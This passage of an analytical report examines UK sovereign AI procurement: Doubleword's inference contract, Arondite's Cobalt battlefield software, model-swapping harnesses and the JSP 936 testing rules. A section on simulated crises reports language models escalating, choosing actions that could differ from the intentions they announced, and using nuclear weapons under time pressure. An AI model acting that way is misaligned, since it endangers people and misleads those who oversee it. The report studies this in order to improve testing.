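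This is a convincing argument against royalties. With a royalty of 2%, Doubleword would need £100 million of sales before the government recovered its £2 million. Few start-ups sell that much, and officials would have to check the accounts of dozens of small companies to collect what was due. Private investors might also pay less for a company that owed the state part of its income. Shares could bring in far more from a rare success, but Sovereign AI has a separate fund for buying them, and a start-up that had to hand over shares to win a contract would in effect be paying its customer.

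The government's answer is less convincing on the price it will pay later. Suppose Doubleword meets its target and halves the cost of inference. If it passes on the whole saving, the government recovers its £2 million once it has run work that would have cost £4 million at the old price. But Doubleword will own the improvement and can decide what to charge for it. If it passes on only a quarter of the saving, the government's price falls by 12.5%, and the government breaks even only after running work that would have cost £16 million at the old price. A promise to charge public bodies no more than its best private customer would cost Doubleword little and would not put off investors. Neither the April notice nor Salvador's summary of the guidance includes such a promise, though officials could still negotiate one in an individual contract.

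The benefits to growth are also uncertain, since a foreign company could buy Doubleword and move its engineers abroad, and many of the jobs and much of the tax revenue would go with them.

Competition between suppliers could protect the public better than a stake in any one of them. On 8 September, eight days after the scheme opened, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the regulator that had earlier measured Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of the cloud market, published *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026). In the foreword, the CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, and chief executive, Sarah Cardell, argued that competition policy can help ministers support "dynamic, innovative and resilient markets from the outset", as well as deal with problems after they arise. They drew on two years of work on subjects including growing companies, cloud services, defence and bid rigging, in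 which companies secretly agree who will win a contract.

By that standard the scheme's design is mixed. It lets in small companies that financial tests would have excluded, which should give public bodies more suppliers to choose from. But it also keeps out foreign companies with no British registration, some of which may be better or cheaper. And if each problem has a single winner, the government could spend money turning a start-up into the only practical supplier. Officials can reduce that risk while the sums are small by paying a second company to work on the same problem, or by requiring the winner's software to use published interfaces that rival products could also use. If another company could run the same open-weight models on the same public computers, Doubleword would have good reason to share its savings.

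## Arondite and AI for frontline forces, 2023 to 2026

Will Blyth, a former British Army officer, and Rob Underhill founded Arondite in London in December 2023. Concept Ventures and Creator Fund, two early-stage investors, led its first funding round of $2.25 million in 2024. Index Ventures, a much larger firm, led a $10 million round in early 2025. Concept Ventures says the first uses of Arondite's software include minefield clearance and "counter-intrusion".

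*UK defence AI startup Arondite raises $30M Series A led by HV* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 7 December 2026, five days after ministers announced the Sovereign AI contract, that Arondite had raised another $30 million (about £22 million). The German investor HV Capital led the round, joined by Schroders Capital and the American firm Paladin Capital Group. Investors usually take weeks or months to agree a deal of this size, so they had probably decided before the award, although they may well have known it was coming.

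Arondite tripled its staff to 80 during 2026 and expects to have about 150 by the summer of 2027, according to the Cabinet Office. It will work with the Norwegian armed forces, Norwegian industry and other NATO allies from its new office in Oslo. Arondite plans to spend £35 million there over five years, more than the value of the whole December procurement round. It will need more sales or more investors to pay for this and for about 70 additional staff.

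### From a drone's camera to a commander and back

Barbod Namini, a partner at HV Capital, told Stanciuc that European forces are buying drones, sensors and autonomous systems faster than they can integrate them. Each product tends to come with its own control screen, so a headquarters with six products needs six screens, and someone has to retype positions from one into another.

Cobalt should replace that arrangement with one picture of what every sensor has found and one way to give orders to every machine. Concept Ventures calls it "hardware-agnostic", meaning it works with equipment from any manufacturer. Systems of this kind usually handle information similarly, though Cobalt may differ in the details.

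A commando unit in northern Norway might be flying a small drone at 120 metres when its camera passes over a lorry on a forest track. An AI model trained to recognise vehicles, running on the drone or a nearby computer, would label the object "lorry", draw a box around it in the image and give a confidence score, such as 0.87 out of 1.

That gives the lorry's position in the picture, and the software calculates its position on the map from the drone's position and the angle of its camera. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal and the ground is flat, the lorry is 120 ÷ tan 30°, or about 208 metres, in front of the drone. If the true angle is 28 degrees, the distance is about 226 metres. An error of two degrees therefore misplaces the lorry by about 18 metres, so a good system stores the likely error along with the position.

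The software then turns the sighting into a standard record of the object, place, time, source and degree of certainty, and compares it with other sensors' reports. If a ground radar detected something moving 15 metres away four seconds earlier, it is probably the same lorry, so the software merges the two records and the commander sees one symbol on the map. The commander sees two lorries if the software fails to merge them, but a real second lorry can disappear from the map if it merges records too readily.

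To get a closer look, the commander selects the symbol. The software checks which drones are near enough, have enough battery and may fly in that airspace, and offers two. The commander picks one. Cobalt translates the order into the commands that drone's manufacturer uses, and the drone flies off and sends its pictures back through Cobalt. Arondite says it designed Cobalt so that people keep the final decision, which here would be what to do with the lorry.

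In this example, only recognising the lorry requires an AI model. Ordinary software can do the geometry, merging, map, checks and translation, although AI can help with some of these too. So a unit ought to be able to change the model without touching the rest. This also means most of the engineering, and most of what would be hard to replace, is in the software around the model.

### The Royal Navy's order for UK Commando Force

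Cobalt's largest known customer is UK Commando Force, which is built around the Royal Marines. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the head of the armed forces, announced the Royal Navy's deal on 12 November 2026 aboard the aircraft carrier HMS Prince of Wales. The Ministry of Defence says the navy will put the software into commando units and connect all of the force's sensors, autonomous machines and data feeds to it. Chapman (2026), in *Arondite to equip UK Commando Force with Cobalt AI software*, called it "battlefield decision-making software", although the ministry itself claims that Cobalt will help commandos make decisions faster.

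The ministry described the deal only as "multi-million pound". Arondite told the trade publication Tectonic Defense that it was worth roughly £6 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Britain Bought the Glue* (2026). If so, the navy is paying about twice as much to deploy Cobalt as Sovereign AI is paying to extend it. Both sums are small for defence. Commando Force is due to receive a separate £100 million for new capabilities.

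Norwegian units will try Cobalt alongside British commandos during upcoming deployments. Both countries belong to the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European states, and the ministry hopes the software will help their forces coordinate. This is harder than connecting one country's equipment because the two forces own different drones and radios, and each will want to decide which of its information the other can see.

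The Cabinet Office says Sovereign Harness will complement Arondite's "ongoing operational work" with the commandos and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade. The new project therefore starts with soldiers and marines who already know Arondite's product, which should make testing easier.

### Taskforce RAID

Sovereign Harness is part of an effort led by the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched in June 2026. The taskforce reports directly to Knighton. In its launch announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the government said that "military and technical experts" led the unit but did not name a head. Dan Rodenhurst, the ministry's digital chief, has AI teams that help to develop the taskforce, according to *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*.

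Knighton explained the taskforce in a speech on 10 June, published as *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He argued that the forces should revise their assumptions about AI every six months, and that a side that could adopt new models that quickly would have a clear advantage. To show the pace of change, he pointed to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been released the day before and already ranked first on a difficult test of academic knowledge. Two days after the speech, the American export order forced Anthropic to switch the model off.

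There is a strong argument for making models replaceable. A force that wanted the best model had reason to install Fable 5 on the Wednesday and would have needed to replace it by the weekend.

On the day of the speech, Knighton, John Healey (then Defence Secretary) and three other defence leaders wrote to everyone in the department. In their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they promised to look for a modular way of buying AI that "avoids vendor lock-in", meaning that the ministry can leave a supplier without great cost. They wanted it to be especially easy for small British companies. They also promised to work with Washington to get access to the most advanced American models. So the ministry wants to use American models while it can get them and to have an alternative ready for when it can't.

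Taskforce RAID has four problems to work on:

- combining intelligence from many sources
- mapping the radio and radar signals around a force
- speeding up military planning
- controlling swarms of drones

The Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas, is to start planning with several AI agents working together. Knighton complained that military headquarters had "ballooned in size" over the past 20 to 30 years.

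The government allotted the taskforce £100 million, according to its official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The taskforce can hire people outside the standard process, spend money without several layers of approval and take problems straight to senior officials. In June, Knighton credited it with getting new AI models for underwater detection into service faster than the forces had expected. He did not say how much faster, or how well the models worked. Its first industry partners included Rowden, a British engineering company.

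Companies can send the taskforce ideas through its Industry Front Door, but according to the official page this is not a procurement process, so a start-up could interest the taskforce and still have no contract. Sovereign AI's procurement scheme can provide one. That is probably the taskforce's main gain from the arrangement, since £3.1 million is small compared with the taskforce's own budget.

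Some people in the industry doubt that any taskforce can fix the ministry's buying habits. Craig Beddis, who runs the defence simulation company Hadean, said in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* (Coulter, 2026) that start-ups cannot live on free trials while contracts take months or years to negotiate. Andy Bloxham, an investor at Foresight Group, thought the taskforce was a credible attempt to move at the speed of software, but that it had been added to a system never built to move that fast.

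Arondite's experience since then is mildly encouraging. It won its contract about three months after the procurement scheme opened, which is quick by the standard Beddis described. But this was a modest research contract awarded under special rules. Beddis's complaint will matter more if Sovereign Harness works and the ministry has to find the money to supply it to many more units.

Others worry about too much speed and too little scrutiny. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns about human control, citing secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Easier model changes make this concern more pressing, because someone has to check each new model before a unit relies on it.

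### How Sovereign Harness could make models replaceable

The Cabinet Office says Sovereign Harness "extends two new novel AI capabilities" across Cobalt and will let the forces use models from a wide range of suppliers. Swapping models is presumably one of the two capabilities. The other could be help with planning, one of the taskforce's priorities, but that is a guess.

The project's name comes from "harness", an AI engineering term for the software around a language model. A model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness supplies it with instructions and information, lets it use tools, and does something with its answer. With a suitable harness, a model asked "Which of our vehicles can reach the bridge tonight?" can look up fuel levels and road conditions before it replies, instead of having to guess.

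Engineers usually make the model inside a harness replaceable by using a common interface, adapters, separate storage and routing. Arondite may do some of this differently.

A common interface is a fixed format for requests and replies. In the example of the lorry, the map software would send every picture in the same format to whichever vehicle-recognition model the unit was using. The model would always return a list of objects, each with a label, a confidence score and the pixel coordinates of the corners of its box. The unit could then switch models without changing the map software.

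Models from different suppliers rarely produce exactly that reply, so each one needs an adapter, a small program that translates its output. For example, the unit might want a new model that is better at finding camouflaged vehicles but gives the centre and width of each box as fractions of the picture instead of the corners. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the adapter would convert a centre of 0.5 and a width of 0.1 into a box running from pixel 864 to pixel 1,056. An engineer could write that conversion in an afternoon.

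The confidence scores are harder to adapt. At a score of 0.8, the old model might have been right eight times out of ten and the new one only six. If Cobalt alerts the commander at 0.8, the share of false alerts would then double from two in ten to four in ten, even though the new model may be better overall. The adapter has to rescale the scores, and to do that properly, someone must first run the new model on pictures whose correct answers are known.

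Connecting to a language model is often easy, because many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. But the same instructions can produce a short, useful answer from one model and three pages from another. A model might also refuse any request about weapons. Engineers often spend weeks adjusting instructions to suit one model, and they may have to repeat much of that work when they replace it.

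Separate storage means keeping the unit's records outside both the model and its supplier's service. The reports, maps, past conversations and rules about who may see what stay with the harness, which passes the model only what each task requires. If a corporal asks about an operation restricted to officers, the harness should withhold the file, whichever model is in use. A unit that left its records and permissions with the supplier would have to rebuild them every time it changed model.

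Even then, a unit that changes models has to redo some work. To let a model search 50,000 reports by meaning, engineers commonly use a second model to convert each report into a long list of numbers, which are similar for reports on similar subjects. Another supplier's model will produce entirely different numbers, so the unit has to convert all 50,000 reports again, which takes only computing time if it has kept the originals. A unit that has given a model extra training on its own pictures cannot move that training into a rival model, but it can train the rival on the same pictures.

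Routing means choosing a model for each task. The harness might send pictures to the vehicle-recognition model, long intelligence reports to a large language model, and simple questions to a small one that answers faster. It can also be set to try another model if the large one does not respond within ten seconds. A headquarters with this fallback could have lost Fable 5 on 12 June and carried on with a weaker model, perhaps without most of its staff noticing. Staff should still be told about the switch, because a weaker model makes more mistakes.

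### Poor links, small computers and secret networks

All this is fairly routine in an office with a fast internet connection. But the armed forces asked bidders for AI that works on networks that are cut off and hold information at different levels of secrecy, which considerably reduces the choice of models.

If an enemy is jamming the radio, a patrol cannot send questions to a data centre, so it needs a language model that runs on a computer it carries. The computer's memory is the first limit on the model's size. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits loses some quality but shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. A model with 70 billion parameters still needs about 35 gigabytes after the same rounding, as well as a more powerful computer, which will drain a battery faster.

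Changing the model in the field can be slow. Sending the 4-gigabyte model over a one-megabit-per-second radio link would take almost nine hours, even with no interruptions and no other traffic. It would be better to bring it on a memory stick. Units would probably load several models before they set out and switch between them.

A patrol with no connection cannot reach most closed models, so it must usually choose among open-weight models and models made specially for the forces. On a Norwegian hillside, it may therefore have less choice than "a wide range of suppliers" suggests, even if that phrase is accurate in London.

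Between the two, a larger headquarters could bring a small data centre. Microsoft and Armada sell one that can run with an intermittent connection or none, according to Microsoft's *Building sovereign AI at the edge*. It could run much bigger models than a laptop. But both companies are American, and a British force that bought one would still need them for repairs and new versions.

Restoring a broken link creates another problem. During two hours without contact, the patrol may have marked the lorry as destroyed while headquarters moved its marker to another road on the basis of an older report. The software has to combine the two versions, and if it keeps whichever entry someone typed last, it may keep the wrong one. It therefore needs to record when each sighting happened and show people the conflicts it cannot settle.

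The forces keep secret data on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet, so models used there cannot run in a supplier's public cloud. Staff have to check a new model's file and move it onto the network by an approved route. The questions put to the model and its answers may also be secret. If engineers train a model further on secret reports, they have to treat the model itself as secret, because it may reproduce parts of those reports.

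Sovereign Harness may therefore need a separate copy for each level of secrecy, each with its own list of approved models. In their June letter, the defence leaders set a goal of making advanced models available on networks at every level "as soon as possible". For closed models, that will depend on whether the developers agree to install them there.

### Dependence on the company in the middle

CNCF's *Control the harness, own your sovereignty* (2026), a blog post from a foundation that looks after widely used open-source software, has a title that could serve as Arondite's sales pitch. It also raises the awkward question of whether the Ministry of Defence can own its sovereignty when Arondite controls the harness.

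A hypothetical example shows how the dependence arises. Suppose a force has 40 kinds of drone, sensor and radio, and uses five AI models. Connecting each kind of equipment directly to each model would take 200 connections. With Cobalt in the middle, the force would need only 45, one for each kind of equipment and one for each model. Adding a sixth model would then take one new connection instead of 40, which gives the force a good reason to buy Cobalt.

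Sovereign Harness would make it cheap to switch AI models, but it would also make Arondite harder to replace. To move from Cobalt to a rival product, the force would have to make all 45 connections again, transfer its records and retrain everyone who uses the screens. Leaving becomes more expensive as the navy connects more equipment to Cobalt.

That could still be a good exchange for Britain. Arondite is British and most of its staff work there, so a foreign government could not stop it serving the Royal Navy as easily as Washington stopped Anthropic. The ministry is also one of Arondite's most important customers and can expect it to listen, whereas Anthropic had much less reason to worry about losing British military business. Foreign investors own part of Arondite, and a foreign company might one day want to buy the rest, but ministers can block such a takeover on national security grounds.

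A small company brings other risks. Arondite is three years old, is about to double its staff and has plans that cost more than it has just raised. If it ran out of money, the navy would lose the company's support even if no foreign government intervened. Arondite told Stanciuc that it sees growing demand outside defence. If it gained many other customers, it would also have less reason to keep its prices low for the ministry or to put the navy's requests first.

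Buyers in other countries face the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a "sprawling market" in which large American companies adapt their products for foreign governments and smaller companies build systems for their own countries. Both kinds of product are sold as sovereign AI, so a buyer can learn little from the label about which supplier it will need in five years.

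Arondite's competitors may limit its power. According to Nexithon Technologies, Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, has published the interfaces of its Battlesuite software on the code-sharing site GitHub so that other companies can connect their products to it. Nexithon considers it an open question whether software companies like Arondite or the big makers of military equipment will end up with most of the profit. The ministry would benefit most if neither could shut the other out.

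Open standards would help most with the 40 connections to equipment. The ministry's research laboratory developed one called SAPIENT, which lets sensors and control software from different companies exchange sightings in the same format. Many small drones accept commands in another open format, MAVLink. If Cobalt uses standards like these wherever it can, most of the equipment would work with a rival product after modest changes, but if it uses formats that only Arondite understands, the force would have to rebuild the connections. ONNX, an open file format for AI models, lets vehicle-recognition models, for example, run in software from many suppliers.

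The ministry would depend much less on Arondite if the licence allowed ministry engineers, or any company the ministry chose, to write adapters without asking Arondite's permission or paying a fee. They would need full instructions for the interface and some protection against sudden changes to it, such as a year's notice. Otherwise Arondite could decide which AI models the forces could use, and how soon, by choosing which adapters to write first. It might have good commercial reasons to favour a partner's model or one of its own.

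Exit terms would have to cover the force's records, including the history of sightings, the permissions and the log of which model produced each answer. The ministry should be able to export these records in a documented format at no extra charge. Arondite should also have to keep Cobalt running at an agreed price while a replacement is installed, since a navy cannot go without its map for six months. The terms should also give the ministry access to Cobalt's source code if Arondite fails.

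The ministry could test how much it depends on Arondite before it buys more. It could give another company a copy of Cobalt, the published instructions and a month to connect one new drone and one new AI model, with no help from Arondite. If the company succeeded, the ministry would know that it could add equipment and models without asking Arondite. A second trial would show whether the ministry could replace Cobalt, by requiring a rival product to load the force's exported records and display them correctly.

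## Testing military AI when the model can be replaced

When it announced Arondite's contract, the Cabinet Office wrote that Britain must implement AI tools for defence "ethically, responsibly and rapidly". Sovereign Harness mainly helps with speed. But even if engineers can replace a model in an afternoon, testing the new one could take weeks, so testing may determine how often the forces can change models.

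### Rules for planning software and for weapons

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), includes five ethical principles. They require staff to consider how a system affects people, make named humans responsible for it, ensure that the people involved understand it well enough, reduce bias and harm, and show that it is reliable and secure.

These principles are too general to settle whether a particular model is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence sets more detailed rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which is an internal directive rather than an Act of Parliament. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. The current public version, V1.1, dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review has just fallen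 due.

JSP 936 applies to planning software as well as to weapons. Its examples include tools that suggest courses of action, allocate tasks or plan supplies, and software that recognises objects in surveillance footage. It excludes ordinary office assistants if their output poses little risk. The ethical principles apply at every technology readiness level, so they already cover Sovereign Harness, which is still a research project.

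The level of approval depends on the risk that remains after precautions. Commands and agencies can approve minor and moderate risks themselves, while the most serious go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention. A senior officer responsible for AI must also be satisfied that any foreign model meets British policy. That requirement will matter for Sovereign Harness if the "wide range of suppliers" includes American companies.

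Only some military software needs legal review as a weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain, as a party, to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. A drone that selects and attacks vehicles needs this review, but software that plans fuel deliveries doesn't. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify, because a person may give the order but rely on the software to decide what to attack. Even if the software doesn't need a weapons review, the law of armed conflict applies to how a commander acts on its advice.

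A project that can't comply with a requirement of the ministry's directive, JSP 936, may depart from it after assessing and managing the extra risk. In a covering note, the ministry called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. In a 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty with the directive, including managing evidence and the way people work with AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that it provides a foundation but that the ministry needs better methods, guidance and skills to apply it.

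### Why a new model needs new tests

Under JSP 936, staff who update an AI system must test both its new behaviour and the behaviour it already had. An update can fix one fault and introduce another. Replacing the whole model is a bigger change than most updates, so the need to test both is greater.

Suppose a brigade uses a language model to plan supply routes, and its staff test two models on 100 planning problems. Twenty involve bridges that may be too weak for the lorries. The first model gets 18 of the bridge problems and 72 of the others right. The second gets 10 of the bridge problems and all 80 of the others right. Both score 90%. If the brigade deploys to a country full of rivers, where 60% of its problems involve such bridges, the first model will still be right about 90% of the time, but the second will be right only about 70% of the time.

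The models may also interpret the same instructions differently. If the instruction is "keep the convoy safe", one model might choose a longer road that avoids the enemy, while another might recommend attacking the enemy's position first. Either could be a sensible reading, but a commander who has spent six months with the first model may not realise that its replacement needs to be told not to recommend an attack.

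It is also hard to decide how big a change must be to require new tests. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises the US directive on autonomous weapons for not defining a "substantial" model update. JSP 936 also leaves some of this to judgement. A new model from a different company clearly needs new tests. It is less clear whether staff should retest when a supplier slightly alters a closed model but keeps its name, or when an engineer rewrites the instructions sent with every request.

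### What language models have done in simulated crises

Most public evidence on language models in military decisions comes from simulated crises in which the models play governments or their leaders. Much of this work follows a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In that study, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight AI "nations" spent 14 simulated days choosing from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

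A more recent experiment shows how misleading an average can be. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the crisis and predicted each other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

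Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played each other six times. Claude won all three games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. GPT-5.2 was also much more aggressive when time was short, so an officer who tested it only without a deadline would have seen a cautious model. It used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

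The sample is small, and the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, so the stories may have caused part of the change. Payne acknowledges this but thinks time pressure is the more likely explanation, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which might behave differently. The tested models were also playing heads of government trying to win a game, a very different task from helping a brigade plan its supplies.

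The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what any model would do in a real headquarters, but better evidence about how to test one. Staff should try each candidate with and without deadlines, when winning and when losing, and examine the results for each condition separately. They could also test for breaches of the law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts the 2024 design to measure legal risk and moral harm in plausible conflicts.

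A model can score highly on easy questions and still be unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

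Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time has about an 89% chance of answering four independent questions correctly in a row. At the same accuracy, a 20-step supply plan that a single mistake would ruin has only about a 54% chance of being sound. Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. These results are a reason for caution at any headquarters that wants a general-purpose model to read maps or drone footage.

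### How many trials are enough

Testers can work out how high a model's failure rate could plausibly be, but they can't prove that the model never fails. Suppose the brigade's new model plans 200 routes and an expert finds nothing seriously wrong with any of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one plan succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 200 independent plans all succeed is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

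The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which all 200 trials would succeed only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick approximation, and here it also gives 1.5%. So after 200 perfect trials, the brigade can be reasonably confident that the model fails no more than about 15 times in 1,000.

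If the brigade requests 40 plans a day, a 1.5% failure rate means about four bad plans a week. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%, or roughly one bad plan every 25 days, would take 3/0.001 = 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 4,700. An expert who spends 15 minutes on each plan would need 750 hours, or 20 working weeks, to check 3,000 plans, and the developer might have released a better model by then.

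The brigade may not need a bound as low as 0.1%. Under UK Ministry of Defence policy, confidence should be in proportion to the risk, and where AI replaces human planning, testers may be able to argue that it is no riskier than the human planners were. If human planners make a serious mistake in 2% of routes, 200 trials without such a mistake are enough to suggest that the model is no worse. A model that helps to distinguish enemy vehicles from ambulances would need far more trials.

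The result of those 200 trials doesn't apply to a new model, because they measured how the old model behaved. A quick check of the new model isn't much help, because a model that fails 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 trials without a mistake.

When the model is replaced, the brigade can reuse its planning problems and the answers its experts have agreed on, and it needn't retest parts of the software that the change doesn't affect. Ordinary software can check whether every bridge on a route will bear the lorries' weight, and might run 3,000 such checks overnight. The experts could then spend their time on questions that need judgement, such as whether the enemy would expect the convoy to take that route.

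This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the model will do. If testers write ten problems and word each one 20 ways, they have 200 trials but perhaps little more information than ten would give. With ten independent trials, a perfect score leaves an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. Testing the model on 200 summer routes in Wiltshire would also reveal little about how it plans for a Norwegian winter.

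AI agents make both assumptions harder to defend. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. Because an agent works through many steps, an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the agent also remembers previous tasks, its behaviour can change even though nobody has installed a new model. An agent that maintains a map of enemy positions, for example, might save its own guess that a lorry is still in a village and later treat the guess as a sighting.

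Richard and colleagues recommend approving agents for narrowly defined jobs and setting conditions under which the test results expire. The brigade might approve a model to plan road supply in northern Norway until 1 June and make a named officer responsible for withdrawing it sooner if its memory, tools or instructions change. This would be more useful than a certificate that the model is safe for military planning, but someone would have to track the expiry dates.

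### Who will do the testing

The ministry can already compare models before choosing one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* introduced a platform, developed with the British company Advai, that draws on JSP 936 and can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. In a September 2026 tender notice, the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) required companies to register on the platform before entering a competition.

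The Model Arena could help decide which models belong on the list for Sovereign Harness, but it can't replace field testing. The ministry describes it as a step before more comprehensive tests. A model might do well on the platform and still give bad advice when a patrol's radio fails and half the reports are two hours old.

In June the defence leaders went further in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, promising to work with the AI Security Institute to explore ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That would suit Sovereign Harness well, but it is very ambitious. General tests can show that a model follows instructions or resists manipulation, but someone still has to write and mark realistic problems for each military task.

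No test plan for Sovereign Harness appears to be public. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't specify the tasks, the pass marks, the number of trials, who will approve a new model, or what sort of change would require a retest. The ministry has good reasons to keep the test problems secret, since an enemy could learn from them and a developer could train a model to pass them. But it could publish the procedure and the general standard without revealing the problems.

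Without a published plan, outsiders can't tell whether the ministry will pay for enough testing. Arondite's £3.1 million has to cover the whole project, including building the two new capabilities. The law firm Burges Salmon expects suppliers to face more questions about how they manage and document legal and ethical risks, and answering them would be a considerable burden for a company of 80 people. If each new model needs its own evidence file, the ministry will have to decide whether Arondite, the model's developer or ministry staff should produce it.

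### Do faster options weaken human judgement?

Critics of military AI worry that the person who formally makes a decision may gradually stop thinking about it. A staff officer with ten minutes to review three plans has 200 seconds for each. If AI produces 12 plans, the officer has only 50 seconds for each. The officer may read them all carefully at first, but after 100 sensible recommendations will probably approve whichever plan is at the top of the list.

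There is good evidence that this happens in other kinds of work. Richard and colleagues summarise research in which more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation failed. People also paid less attention as a system became more reliable. In studies of people supervising machines remotely, or several at once, the time available to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of how well they took over.

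AI can also influence a decision by how it describes the facts, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues about public services. If the software leaves a village off the map, an officer can choose freely among several routes and still unknowingly send a convoy through that village. Keeping a person in charge doesn't prevent this if everything that person sees comes from the same faulty summary. Partly for this reason, JSP 936 recommends identifying other sources of information when AI gives advice, and having an expert check its output before important or risky decisions.

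Supporters reply that people still make the decisions, and that AI may help them make better ones. A tired staff of six might produce two plans overnight, both resembling what they did last time. AI could suggest a third plan nobody had considered, or show that both plans depend on the same bridge. If it drafts in ten minutes what used to take six hours, the commander could spend much of the saved time looking for weaknesses. The ministry expects AI to make planning faster and more rigorous. Its policy requires "meaningful human control" and keeps humans accountable for the results.

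There is less evidence for this reply. Research on automation supports the claims about routine performance and workload, and showing people how a system works tends to improve their awareness. But the ministry's directive and June letter contain no measurements showing that commanders who see more options make better choices. Commanders may not get the time saved either, because if a headquarters can plan in ten minutes, its superiors may soon expect a new plan every hour.

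The critics therefore have the better evidence, but much of it comes from people supervising vehicles, robots and other machines, not from military staff using language models to plan. Richard and colleagues left human oversight out of their assessment of testing methods, partly because studying it requires experiments with people. The crisis simulations don't resolve the question, because they only show what models choose when nobody can overrule them.

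The forces could test this themselves during the trials of Sovereign Harness by giving the same problem to 20 planning teams with AI and 20 without, then asking experienced officers to judge the plans without knowing which teams had used it. Some of the AI's suggestions would contain a deliberate error, such as a route over a bridge too weak for the lorries, and the teams without AI would receive the same faulty suggestions from a human colleague. This would be more informative than counting how often officers approve the software's advice, because approvals rise both when the advice is good and when people stop checking it.

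If the teams with AI missed more of the errors, the ministry could require officers to sketch their own plan before seeing the software's options. It would also need to repeat the trial after a major change of model, since people who have learned to catch one model's mistakes may not recognise another's.

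## Doubleword and the cost of running AI models for government, 2021 to 2026

Meryem Arik, Jamie Dborin and Fergus Finn founded Doubleword in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Arik and Dborin had both studied physics at Somerville College, Oxford. Dborin and Finn then did postdoctoral research at University College London, where they worked on compressing quantum machine learning models. According to Startups Magazine, they realised that some of the same techniques could make ordinary AI models cheaper to run.

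Doubleword, formerly TitanML, sold software that let businesses run AI models on their own machines. Arik (2025), in *Doubleword raises $12M Series A led by Dawn Capital*, announced an investment of $12 million (about £9 million) and said the company had already expanded into the United States. Its customers include drug companies, manufacturers and financial firms. More recently, Doubleword has concentrated on large jobs that can wait, such as processing a million documents overnight. The company says it aims to make inference 100 times cheaper, a much larger reduction than the 50% cost cut in its government contract.

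### His Majesty's Token Service and Isambard-AI

Doubleword will first test His Majesty's Token Service on the AI Research Resource, including its best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol. After a visit, Olson (2026) reported in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that the British government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which started running in July 2025 and fills a room about half the size of a tennis court. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and ranks 15th among the world's supercomputers.

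Almost 4,000 people used Isambard-AI in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, and every call for access has attracted more applications than the machine could take. Summarising letters for a department takes computing time away from research, which has included work on Alzheimer's disease and a Welsh language model. This hardly matters for a trial on a few dozen chips, but it would if the whole civil service came to depend on the machine.

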